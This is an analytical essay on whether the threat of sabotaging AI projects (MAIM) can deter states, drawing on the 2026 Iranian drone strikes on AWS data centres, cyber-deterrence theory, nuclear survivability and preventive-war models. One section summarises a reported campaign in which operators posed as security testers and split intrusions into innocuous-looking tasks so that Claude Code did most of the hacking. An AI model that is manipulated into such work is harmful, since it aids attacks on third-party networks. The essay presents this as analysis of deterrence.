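On 1 March, the second day of the 2026 war, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain that morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes this as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. On 3 March AWS warned that recovery would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

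AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. This protects well against accidents, but an enemy can hit several zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes took out two of the UAE region's three zones, so the standard backup plans failed. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the Gulf had outages.

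The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. Further strikes followed, and in April a second zone failed in Bahrain, making the whole region unavailable. In September, Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three zones in the UAE, and that its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. By then the outage had lasted about six and a half months. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost. But AWS had been advising customers to leave since March, and most in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before April.

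This evidence partly supports both sides of the argument about sabotage. Fairly cheap drones, not hypersonic missiles, put the facilities of one of the world's richest companies out of action for more than half a year, even though the Gulf's defences worked well. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran had launched 5,208 drones by 6 May and that only 253, about 5%, got through. Soliman takes this as evidence that defending AI data centres is feasible. But this interception rate is more reassuring for a country than for the owner of a single data centre, which a few hits can disable.

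However, most customers moved elsewhere. A developer with a finished model and a contract with another cloud company could do the same within weeks. A developer in the middle of a very large training run might not be able to, because it needs many thousands of chips working closely together and few places have that many to spare. The strikes are therefore better evidence that an attack can interrupt the training of a frontier model than that it can keep anyone from running one. In an intelligence recursion, an owner that could spread its AI systems across ordinary servers would be harder to stop than one that depended on a single large site.

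The effect on the Gulf's AI plans is still unclear. In May, Soliman argued that Iran had failed to frighten investors away. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were still planning eight to ten gigawatts of AI computing capacity, and the investment firm Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar. Soliman's argument is plausible, since governments there have cheap energy and can wait decades for a return. By September there was less reason for confidence. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the planned five-gigawatt campus in the UAE, more than a year after it was announced that OpenAI would take about a fifth of the space. Companies put off leases for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that the drones deterred OpenAI.

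Emirati officials have hinted that they may build data centres underground, and drone defences are another option. Soliman recommends spreading sites out, strengthening them and adding spare power and cooling. These are sensible precautions against Iran, but they are also steps that Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to agree not to take. Unless governments make an exception for threats like Iran's, each successful attack on a data centre will make the next one harder, and the vulnerability MAIM depends on will shrink. An exception would create another problem, because a shelter that keeps out Iranian drones also makes a Chinese or American attack harder.

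The strikes are much weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran had announced no red line, and the UAE and Bahrain were not trying to build a superintelligence. The motives RUSI suggests are unrelated to slowing AI research. Iran may have wanted to punish the Gulf states and the United States for the war, to learn what the sites did for their militaries, and to disrupt daily life. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli armed forces used those particular data centres.

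The strikes also don't show what a government would risk in peacetime. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so Iran had much less to lose by attacking an American company's buildings than China would now. Schelling's point about implied promises applies here, since a country that is already being punished has little reason to avoid provoking punishment. Afterwards, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This threat is the most relevant part of the episode, and it would be a useful test of deterrence if any of those companies stopped working with the American military because of it.

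### Would a state dare?

A government that could sabotage a rival's AI project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney regard this as the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which warned of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, and they think a missile strike on a data centre would probably be even riskier. Chinese leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

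Suppose those leaders think there is a 30% chance that an American project will end in domination, that sabotage would stop it half the time, and that sabotage carries a 5% risk of nuclear war. An attack would cut the risk of domination by 15 percentage points and add 5 points to the risk of nuclear war, so it would make sense only if they thought domination at least a third as bad as nuclear war. If sabotage merely delayed the project and cut the risk of domination by 3 points, they would have to think domination at least two thirds worse than nuclear war. In the past, sabotage seems usually to have caused only delay, so a cautious government would have good reason to wait.

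The American threat also has a credibility problem. Few people would believe that a president would start a nuclear war, and risk losing American cities, because a cyberattack had spoiled a training run. The threat is more believable as a response to missiles landing on American soil, especially if they killed people. So a state would most readily risk small, deniable attacks, which Stuxnet suggests cause only short delays. Heavier attacks would do more, as in Iran, but a nuclear power can also deter them more easily.

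The United States could make this problem worse for China by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and making its progress hard to judge from outside. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff in which the two sides had not agreed on red lines or steps of escalation. A president might also find it easier to explain at home than slowing American AI in response to a Chinese threat, which could look like giving in to blackmail.

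There is evidence that fear of retaliation restrains states less than this argument implies. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps assembled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Because they included attacks that governments considered but abandoned, they could study what held governments back as well as what led them to attack. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and they would accept substantial consequences if they saw a serious threat to their security.

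This supports MAIM's central claim that a frightened state will act. It is also consistent with the behaviour of Israel and the United States, which attacked Iran in 2025 and went back to war in 2026 although Iran was bound to retaliate. But most of the countries whose programmes were attacked had no nuclear weapons, and their retaliation, however painful, could not destroy the attacker, whereas the United States and China can destroy each other's cities. A finding that Israel did not fear Iraq's reply in 1981 is therefore weak evidence about whether China would fear America's.

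In what may be the closest precedent, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention. It had an enormous nuclear advantage, China had no bomb, and American officials feared what China would do with one. The United States still did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A state that would not attack under those conditions might well not attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, where the danger is harder to prove. Defenders of MAIM could answer that a superintelligence would threaten far more than a first Chinese bomb did. That is true if their premises are right, but leaders would need to believe those premises very firmly to order an attack.

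Public opinion and law are also obstacles to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments see training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and launching missiles at a data centre as "beyond the pale". For MAIM to work, people would have to see a large enough training run as an act of aggression. Until then, a state that carried out its threat would look like the aggressor and might lose allies.

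The reply is that norms follow strategic realities. Before 1970 no general treaty forbade a state to build nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force that year, nearly every country has promised not to, and Wildeford and Delaney themselves note that building them is now a fairly clear red line for all but the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Opinions about attacks have changed too. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, but ten years later Cheney thanked the pilots.

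Both examples are less encouraging than they look. The treaty took years to negotiate and came more than two decades after Hiroshima had shown what the weapon could do, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. American views of Osirak changed after Iraq invaded Kuwait, so hindsight about Saddam Hussein probably mattered more than any new principle about preventive attacks. If norms take ten or twenty years to catch up with realities, and AI advances as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the change may come too late to help.

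The norm that protects data centres has already weakened in wartime. Under the law of armed conflict, as RUSI explains, a country at war may attack a data centre that its enemy's armed forces run, but not one that serves only civilians. Commercial clouds now serve both. An attacker can rarely tell how much military work a site does, and even if it can, the military benefit has to outweigh the harm to civilians who depend on the same servers. RUSI expects other countries to follow Iran's example. If they do, people may get used to data centres being targets. That would make a wartime attack less shocking, but it would not lead people to accept a peacetime attack on a company that has broken no law, which MAIM requires.

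Abecassis reports that players in tabletop exercises sabotaged one another freely, but only ever slowed AI development. Players risk nothing by ordering a cyberattack, so their readiness to do it is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. The rules and whoever runs the game determine how much each attack slows a project, so the finding that development never stopped may partly reflect what the designers already believed.

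The small sample he acknowledges also matters. Suppose he had watched ten games and seen no halt. Even if the true chance of a halt were 26% per game, that would happen about one time in twenty. The ten games would be good evidence that sabotage does not usually stop AI development under those rules, but they could not show that it never would.

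## Can retaliation deter the use of a dangerous AI capability that already exists?

Once a state has built a dangerous AI system, it is too late for rivals to sabotage the project. They can only try to stop the state from using the system, usually by threatening to retaliate. Such threats have sometimes kept states from using weapons they already had. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye gives the example of chemical weapons in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation in kind kept Hitler from using them against Britain and the United States, but Japan used them against China, which could not retaliate in kind.

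### What a retaliating state needs

Retaliation comes after the damage, so it protects a country only if the attacker believed beforehand that this particular attack would provoke it. The victim must also still have the means to strike back and know whom to strike. Sabotage under MAIM requires neither a surviving arsenal nor a known attacker.

Let B be what the attacker gains and H the harm that a reply would do to it. Let r be the chance that the victim's forces survive, i the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and t the chance that it thinks the attack serious enough to answer. The attacker holds back if

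r · i · t · H > B

Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack would black out much of a country, with B at 100 and H at 1,000. If r is 0.95, i is 0.8 and t is 0.5, the attacker expects to lose 380 from retaliation, so it holds back. It would expect to gain from attacking only if the chance of identification fell below about 0.21. Now suppose a thief values a company's files at 5, and the victim answers one theft in ten with sanctions that set the thief back 20. The thief then expects to lose at most 2, even if the victim identifies it every time. These illustrative numbers show why retaliation can deter a very large attack even when the culprit might not be identified, but may not deter a small one even when identification is certain.

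Retaliation need not use the same kind of weapon as the attack. Nye points out that the United States reserves the right to respond to a cyberattack with diplomatic, economic or military means, and that a Pentagon advisory board called nuclear weapons the "ultimate response". A nuclear power that has fallen behind in AI can therefore still threaten a rival that is ahead.

### Finding the culprit

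Cyberattack is a good test of whether retaliation deters, because states already use AI for it and because malicious code, unlike a missile, usually doesn't reveal where it came from. Hackers can route an attack through servers in several countries, hire criminals to carry it out, or leave clues that point to someone else. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

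Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, and they warn that a state may attack because it thinks it can stay hidden. Finlay and Payne explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that attribution is also a legal obstacle, since a state can hold another responsible only for conduct it can attribute to that state.

Nye thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of identifying an attacker. A government can combine technical evidence with reports from its spies, and it doesn't have to meet the standard of a criminal court. The attacker can deny responsibility but can't be sure how well it has hidden the evidence. Convincing the public is harder. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the United States blamed North Korea without at first revealing how it knew. Many technical experts doubted the accusation until a leak suggested that American spies had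 been inside North Korean networks and so exposed the source of the intelligence.

Deterrence also depends on the number of possible attackers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models several potential attackers and a defender who sees only an uncertain clue about which of them attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, so they become more aggressive too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the economist Sandeep Baliga gives the example of Russia hacking the United States so often that Americans assume Russia is behind hacks by China or France.

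Suppose two states could each have left the same clue, and the victim retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure who attacked. If both attack equally often, the victim is 50% sure of each and never retaliates. If one starts attacking four times as often as the other, the victim becomes 80% sure that this state is responsible and blames it for every attack, including the one in five that the other state carries out. If AI puts serious cyberattacks within reach of more states, more of them could escape retaliation because the most notorious one is blamed.

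Even a victim that knows who carried out a cyberattack may not know why. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that it is hard to judge how much blame a cyberattacker deserves, because attacks have indirect effects and go through several stages that can serve different purposes. An intruder might leave code in a power company's network to gather information or to cause a blackout later. A government that retaliated against what turned out to be spying might look like the aggressor.

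### The stability-instability paradox

Nye's article lists four ways of discouraging cyberattacks. Two are the familiar threats of punishment and denial. The third is entanglement, which means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, as China would be hurt if it wrecked the American economy that buys its exports. The fourth is norms, which make an attack damaging to a state's reputation. Nye concludes that success depends on which method a state uses, whom it wants to deter and what it wants to prevent. He compares deterring cyberattacks to preventing crime, where governments never expect complete success.

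Fischerkeller is much more sceptical in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), which summarises a paper he wrote with the political scientist Richard Harknett, *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argue that deterrence aims to keep adversaries apart by threatening force, but computer networks keep them in constant contact. Fischerkeller says hidden attackers have repeatedly gained from aggression while countries that relied on deterrence lost ground. He wants the United States to operate continually in cyberspace to gain an advantage, a strategy he calls cyber persistence.

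Nye argued in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) that the choice between deterrence and offensive operations is a false dichotomy, because offensive operations can reinforce deterrence. American officials had just said that such operations stopped Russia from disrupting the 2018 congressional election. That example supports both approaches, since the United States interfered with the Russian operation directly and may also have made Russia more cautious afterwards.

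The two camps agree on much of what happens in practice but explain it differently. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the later book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, by Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Harknett, predicts that true cyberwar will be rare and that most operations will do less damage than armed conflict. Nye thinks fear of the consequences helps keep states from the worst attacks, while the persistence theorists think the structure of networks lets states gain so much from smaller operations that they seldom need to go further.

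Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox offers one way to reconcile the two views. If two countries can destroy each other, neither will easily believe that the other would start a nuclear war over a minor injury, so minor injuries become safer to inflict. Lindsay and Gartzke apply the paradox to cyber conflict in *Coercion through Cyberspace*, and *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability* reports statistical tests that link the two. These tests are hard to interpret because most of the countries that are best at hacking also have nuclear weapons. In an earlier article that Nye quotes, Lindsay wrote that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else".

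Nye's own list of cyberattacks fits this description. Attackers disrupted Estonia's internet access for weeks in 2007 and disabled about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. He judges that all the attacks on the list had modest effects on national security. He also warns that describing an escalation ladder too precisely invites an opponent to stay just below the next step. MAIM's recommendation to spell out the ladder has the same drawback.

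### An AI-run campaign below the threshold

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack of this lesser kind. In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

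The operators told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Their software broke each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the systems inside. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Claude also reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

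This is Anthropic's own account, and the company doesn't set out its evidence that China sponsored the group. If the account is right, the campaign was serious spying, but nobody would expect a military response. The consequences Anthropic describes are banned accounts, warnings to affected organisations and a report to the authorities, none of which would do a government much harm.

Two other methods of deterrence also look weaker here. Nye observes that good defences discourage attackers partly by using up their time, but if people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. He also notes that a victim can punish an unknown attacker by publishing its code, which lets everyone fix the flaws it exploits. But GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, so publishing its methods would have destroyed little of value.

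But the group's use of AI made it easier to investigate. It ran the campaign through the service of an American company, Anthropic, which could study its requests and mapped the operation in ten days. A state that used its own model or a downloaded one would leave no such records with a foreign company. Investigators will probably lose some of this advantage as good models become easier to download.

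Threats can sometimes lower the threshold at which deterrence works. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and in the summer of 2015 it signalled that it might impose sanctions. That September, President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. Nye reported at the time that, according to sceptics, some of the theft continued. GTG-1002 later had Claude search one technology company's databases for proprietary information. If China sponsored the group and the aim was commercial, China broke the agreement, which did not cover ordinary intelligence gathering.

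Misuse of Anthropic's models has continued. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, links 37 other group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but the labels don't show which groups work for governments.

### What an undamaged power grid proves

Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful. They observed in September 2025 that no cyberattack had taken down the US power grid, although American threats to punish one have no precise red line. Nye had already asked whether the same fact meant that deterrence had worked. He didn't assume so, and he warned that crediting deterrence in any particular case requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened without it.

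Countries may have reasons other than fear of retaliation for not using a cyberweapon. Nye cites a journalist's report that Russia and China had already planted code in American electrical systems that could shut down large parts of the grid. If so, they were holding back, perhaps because they feared retaliation, but perhaps because they were saving the code for a future war. An attack would also have damaged China's own economy. Attackers can't be sure what a cyberattack on a complicated network will do or how long the effects will last, and such doubts may have kept the United States from using cyberweapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011.

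In December 2015, malicious software cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for three to six hours, showing that an attack on a grid was possible. Unlike the United States, Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, which suggests that American retaliatory power helps deter such attacks. But Ukraine was also already in conflict with Russia, and the attack caused far less damage than a national blackout would.

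The absence of attacks is stronger evidence of deterrence if rivals would have attacked often without the threat of retaliation. Suppose rivals have been able to attack for 20 years but haven't, and someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the threat fully deters them and that it has no effect. If undeterred rivals would attack in 2% of years, there is a 67% chance that they would go 20 years without attacking, so the 20 years without an attack raise the person's confidence in deterrence only from 50% to 60%. If they would attack in 20% of years, that chance is about 1%, and confidence rises to 99%.

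Nobody outside the governments concerned has a good estimate of that rate. Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* blames the slow progress of research on cyber deterrence largely on the lack of access to operational data. Nye thinks people have probably exaggerated the danger of a surprise attack by a major state, so the lower rate seems closer to the truth. The grid's record is therefore modest evidence for deterrence.

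The past record will also become a poorer guide to the future if AI makes cyberattacks on infrastructure easier. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers could switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Operators of power and water systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they can't shut the equipment down. Once states can attack without a rare team of specialists, restraint will depend more on their fear of the consequences.

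### If nuclear forces could no longer survive

In all these cases the victim can still strike back. Nuclear powers try to ensure this by putting some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Cold War strategists usually argued that vulnerable weapons invited attack.

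Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list several ways AI might make nuclear forces vulnerable. It might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, or find every mobile launcher. It might confuse a government with elaborate deceptions, or make possible a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike. They distinguish weapons that would let a state dominate conventional conflicts from those that would give it a strategic monopoly by removing its rivals' nuclear deterrent. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would belong to the first group, because the victim's nuclear missiles would still work.

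The argument that a strategic monopoly ends deterrence is that the expected cost of an attack approaches zero as r does, however sure the victim is of the culprit. But r must get extremely low before nuclear war looks safe. If a state has a 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's ten submarines and launcher groups, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. To keep the risk of losing its own cities to at most 1%, it needs a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. If one submarine escaped and fired 80 warheads, a defence with a 95% chance of stopping each warhead would have less than a 2% chance of stopping them all.

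This calculation treats each target separately, but AI worries strategists because one breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once. An attacker could also disrupt the orders to fire rather than attack the missiles. The rival's safety would then depend on having weapons or communications that the breakthrough did not affect, which is a good reason to keep several different kinds.

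Wildeford and Delaney think a rival could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep them working through an AI-enabled attack. It might take their controls off shared networks, move its launchers more often and deploy more decoys. AI would help with some of this, since a system that is good at finding launchers can also be used to work out how to hide them. They also mention that the rival could steal the leader's model. The theft would not give it a network of undersea sensors or a fleet of interceptors, so the model would mainly help it design countermeasures, which can cost much less than the defences they defeat.

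Hendrycks and colleagues describe what AI might do, and Wildeford and Delaney describe how rivals could likely respond, but neither side backs its claims with a technical assessment. For now, known engineering favours hardening, at least for submarines. Seawater absorbs radar and light, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and AI can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up. Mobile launchers are more exposed, because satellites can photograph them and AI can search the pictures quickly. American missile defence against long-range attack relies on a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea.

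Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the United States spent heavily on a shield against Soviet missiles in the 1980s and failed to build an impenetrable one. A superintelligence might solve problems that defeated human engineers, but a state would still have to build, test and deploy what it designed, and its rivals would probably notice thousands of new interceptors. A secret method of tracking submarines is more worrying because it would give rivals less warning.

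### Which uses retaliation can restrain

Retaliation is most likely to deter a sudden and very destructive AI-enabled attack by one major state on another that has nuclear weapons. The victim could retaliate, its intelligence agencies would probably identify the attacker, and few leaders would risk assuming it would do nothing. States that depend on the world economy have a further reason to hold back. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was less worried about China wrecking infrastructure than about weaker renegade states with "nothing to lose".

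A threat to retaliate protects a country's allies less reliably than it protects the country itself. Nye notes that the American nuclear threat, together with American troops there, helped keep the Soviet Union out of West Berlin but not out of Afghanistan, where the United States had less at stake. By the same reasoning, an American threat to retaliate for a crippling AI-enabled attack on Japan is more believable than the same threat on behalf of a country with no American troops or treaty. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a committed ally may have to rely mostly on its own defences.

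A biological attack would be harder to deter. If a state released a pathogen that AI had helped to design, the victims might take months to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, and longer to prove who was responsible. The attacker's strongest reason for restraint might be the risk that the disease could spread to its own people, and that risk would be smaller if the state had already made a vaccine.

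Spying, theft and political interference will probably continue, because states gain from them and seldom expect retaliation that outweighs the gain. Sanctions and indictments may limit some of this activity, as they seem to have done for a time with China. AI will probably increase the volume of these operations before any government decides the total is intolerable, since each one is too small to provoke a strong response.

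The greatest danger comes from a state that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it can destroy or block its rival's nuclear forces. For example, if an AI system overestimated its ability to track submarines, the state relying on it could lose its fear of retaliation even though the submarines could still retaliate.

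## Does the threat of sabotage prevent war or invite it?

A government that expects a rival to become able to disarm it has a reason to attack while it still can. Under MAIM, this is supposed to deter the rival, which foresees the attack and stops in time. If the rival presses on, the government attacks for the same reason, perhaps starting a war.

### Promises that nobody can believe

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a bargain would have. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival good terms today, but it can't bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand more. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight now.

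Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100 in each of two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes everything for both years, and the war costs each side 10. A would win 60% of the time this year but only 10% of the time next year, because B is getting stronger. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10, or 110, to A, and 70 to B. An agreement that gave A 60 in each year would be better for both, since A would get 120 and B 80. But by next year B could expect 80 from a war, so it wouldn't settle for the 40 that the agreement leaves it. The most B can credibly offer is everything this year, worth 100, and next year A could count on no more than 0.1 × 100 − 10, or 0. That total of 100 is less than the 110 A expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

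Neither state has made a mistake, but the war leaves both worse off. The size of the shift matters most. If A's chance of winning next year were above 20%, B could offer A enough this year to avoid the war.

Superintelligence might produce a shift of the larger kind. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the main dangers of an AI race, and considers it especially plausible if the leader can't credibly commit not to use its AI to dominate others. Sabotage could then substitute for war. If A could spend 5 to slow B's rise, and this kept A's chance next year at 30%, peace would be worth up to 115 to A, which is more than it expects from fighting. This is probably the best theoretical argument for MAIM, since a limited attack, or the fear of one, would slow the shift that makes a larger war attractive. The argument fails if B treats the sabotage as the start of that war.

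Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power so far. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares enough can outbid a strong one. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States, despite its enormous military advantage, has not been able to remove the Kim family or make it give up its nuclear weapons.

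Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to change this. A disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand, so even a very capable AI system couldn't reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. A state that was losing confidence in its missiles could hide nuclear weapons inside its enemy's territory, as smugglers hide drugs. If the oceans became transparent, it could move its submarines to a large lake such as Baikal or Superior. In the example above, these options keep A's chance next year from collapsing, so A has less reason to attack now.

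This addresses only the fear of domination. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, and a rival may want to stop a project because it expects the developer to lose control. Neither a perfectly credible promise of restraint nor submarines in a lake would help in that case.

Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning similarly if they thought they were about to lose the AI race for good. But he also thinks they might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal what they could and put it to better use.

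### Why the United States let China build a bomb

American leaders faced a power shift of this kind in the early 1960s, when they expected China to build nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In the spring of 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. It also said it was doubtful that the United States had found all the important sites, so even a successful attack might only delay the programme by a few years.

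On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than attack the country without provocation. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, which again showed no interest, and bombing China's nuclear sites if a war with China began for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

In Fearon's terms, the shift was too small to be worth a war. The United States would still have thousands of nuclear weapons, and China would at first be unable to deliver one to America. American intelligence was also poor. In late August, analysts judged that China would probably not test before the end of the year, and they expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. An attack based on those beliefs might have missed the most important plant.

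The Soviet Union considered the same step in 1969, when its troops were fighting Chinese troops on their border. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviets struck China's nuclear sites. Like the United States, the Soviet Union did not attack. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and China has never used a nuclear weapon, so the danger that led both countries to consider attacking has not materialised.

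The United States never told China that it would bomb Chinese nuclear plants if China kept working on a bomb, so nobody learned whether a threat would have worked. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb much more than the State Department study found justified, and after a few months of closer analysis the danger looked smaller. A government that feared a rival's AI project might not have months for analysis if the project moved quickly.

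### How a standoff could turn into a war

The RAND critics of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, expect that each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack over a misreading. In a later essay, Mazarr repeats their phrase for the result, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That matters if the aim is to cripple a whole industry, but a recursion might depend on only a few very large data centres, and Iran's drones put several commercial ones out of action.

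Arnold's fear that states will sabotage harmless projects becomes more serious once each side knows that the other has the same fear. Schelling described the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Each might prefer that the burglar left, but may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

A simple model shows how such fear can grow until both sides attack. Suppose being struck does a government 100 units of harm, and striking first prevents this but brings harm of its own, through retaliation and disgrace. Only the government knows how large that second harm is, and it is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 85. If the government sees a 30% chance of being struck, it strikes first when the harm from doing so is below 30, which has a 25/80, or 31%, chance of being true. Its rival, in the same position, can work this out and becomes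 33% likely to strike, and so on until both sides are certain to attack. If the fear starts at 20%, it falls to 19%, then 17%, and eventually to nothing. The tipping point is 25%, so near it a small change in the governments' fear can decide whether they go to war.

The model assumes that striking first protects the attacker, which is less true of AI projects than of nuclear missiles. A nuclear first strike might destroy missiles that would otherwise have hit the attacker, but wrecking a data centre doesn't stop its owner's hackers or missile crews from wrecking one in return. The pressure to strike first is therefore weaker, unless Mazarr is right that a state with superintelligence could block any later attack. In that case, rivals could attack only before the state developed superintelligence, and the state, knowing this, might disable their means of attack first.

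Threats can also be dangerous when nobody intends to carry them out in full. Schelling's solution to unbelievable threats was "the threat that leaves something to chance." A state can believably raise the risk of a war neither side wants, and keep raising it until the other side gives in. He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where someone could fall without choosing to jump.

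The escalation ladder in MAIM can work this way. A government that wouldn't dare to bomb a data centre might still corrupt a training run, and if each such step has a 2% chance of escalating out of control, five of them together have a nearly 10% chance. In Fearon's auction, the side with more at stake can accept more of this risk. Suppose a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 for each side. A developer that values its project at 100 will accept up to a 10% risk of war, and a rival that expects to lose 300 if the project succeeds will accept up to 30%. The developer should give way first, when the risk reaches about 10%. If the developer also values its project at 300, neither gives way until the risk reaches 30%. The threat is most dangerous between two governments that both believe in superintelligence, since neither has much reason to back down.

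Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars nearly always start because leaders decide to fight, not by accident. If so, a crisis over AI would escalate mostly through bad decisions, which better information could improve.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger. They are right about the commitment problem, which arises whenever power is about to shift, whatever the doctrine. In the model of mutual fear, an agreed escalation ladder would help, as they hope, if it reduced fear more than preparing for sabotage increased it. If the ladder convinced both governments that a corrupted training run was not the start of a war, it might lower their fear from 30% to 20%, and the spiral would run in reverse. But if preparing for sabotage meant that each side found the other's hackers in its power grid more often, fear might rise from 20% to 30%. Which effect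 would be larger is a guess, but a ladder the two governments had discussed seems much more likely to calm them than one each had worked out alone.

Mueller shares Nye's worry that precise threats invite an opponent to do everything just short of triggering them. He adds that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. *Against racing to AGI* recalls a saying from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word, so even a well-understood escalation ladder might not reach everyone who matters.

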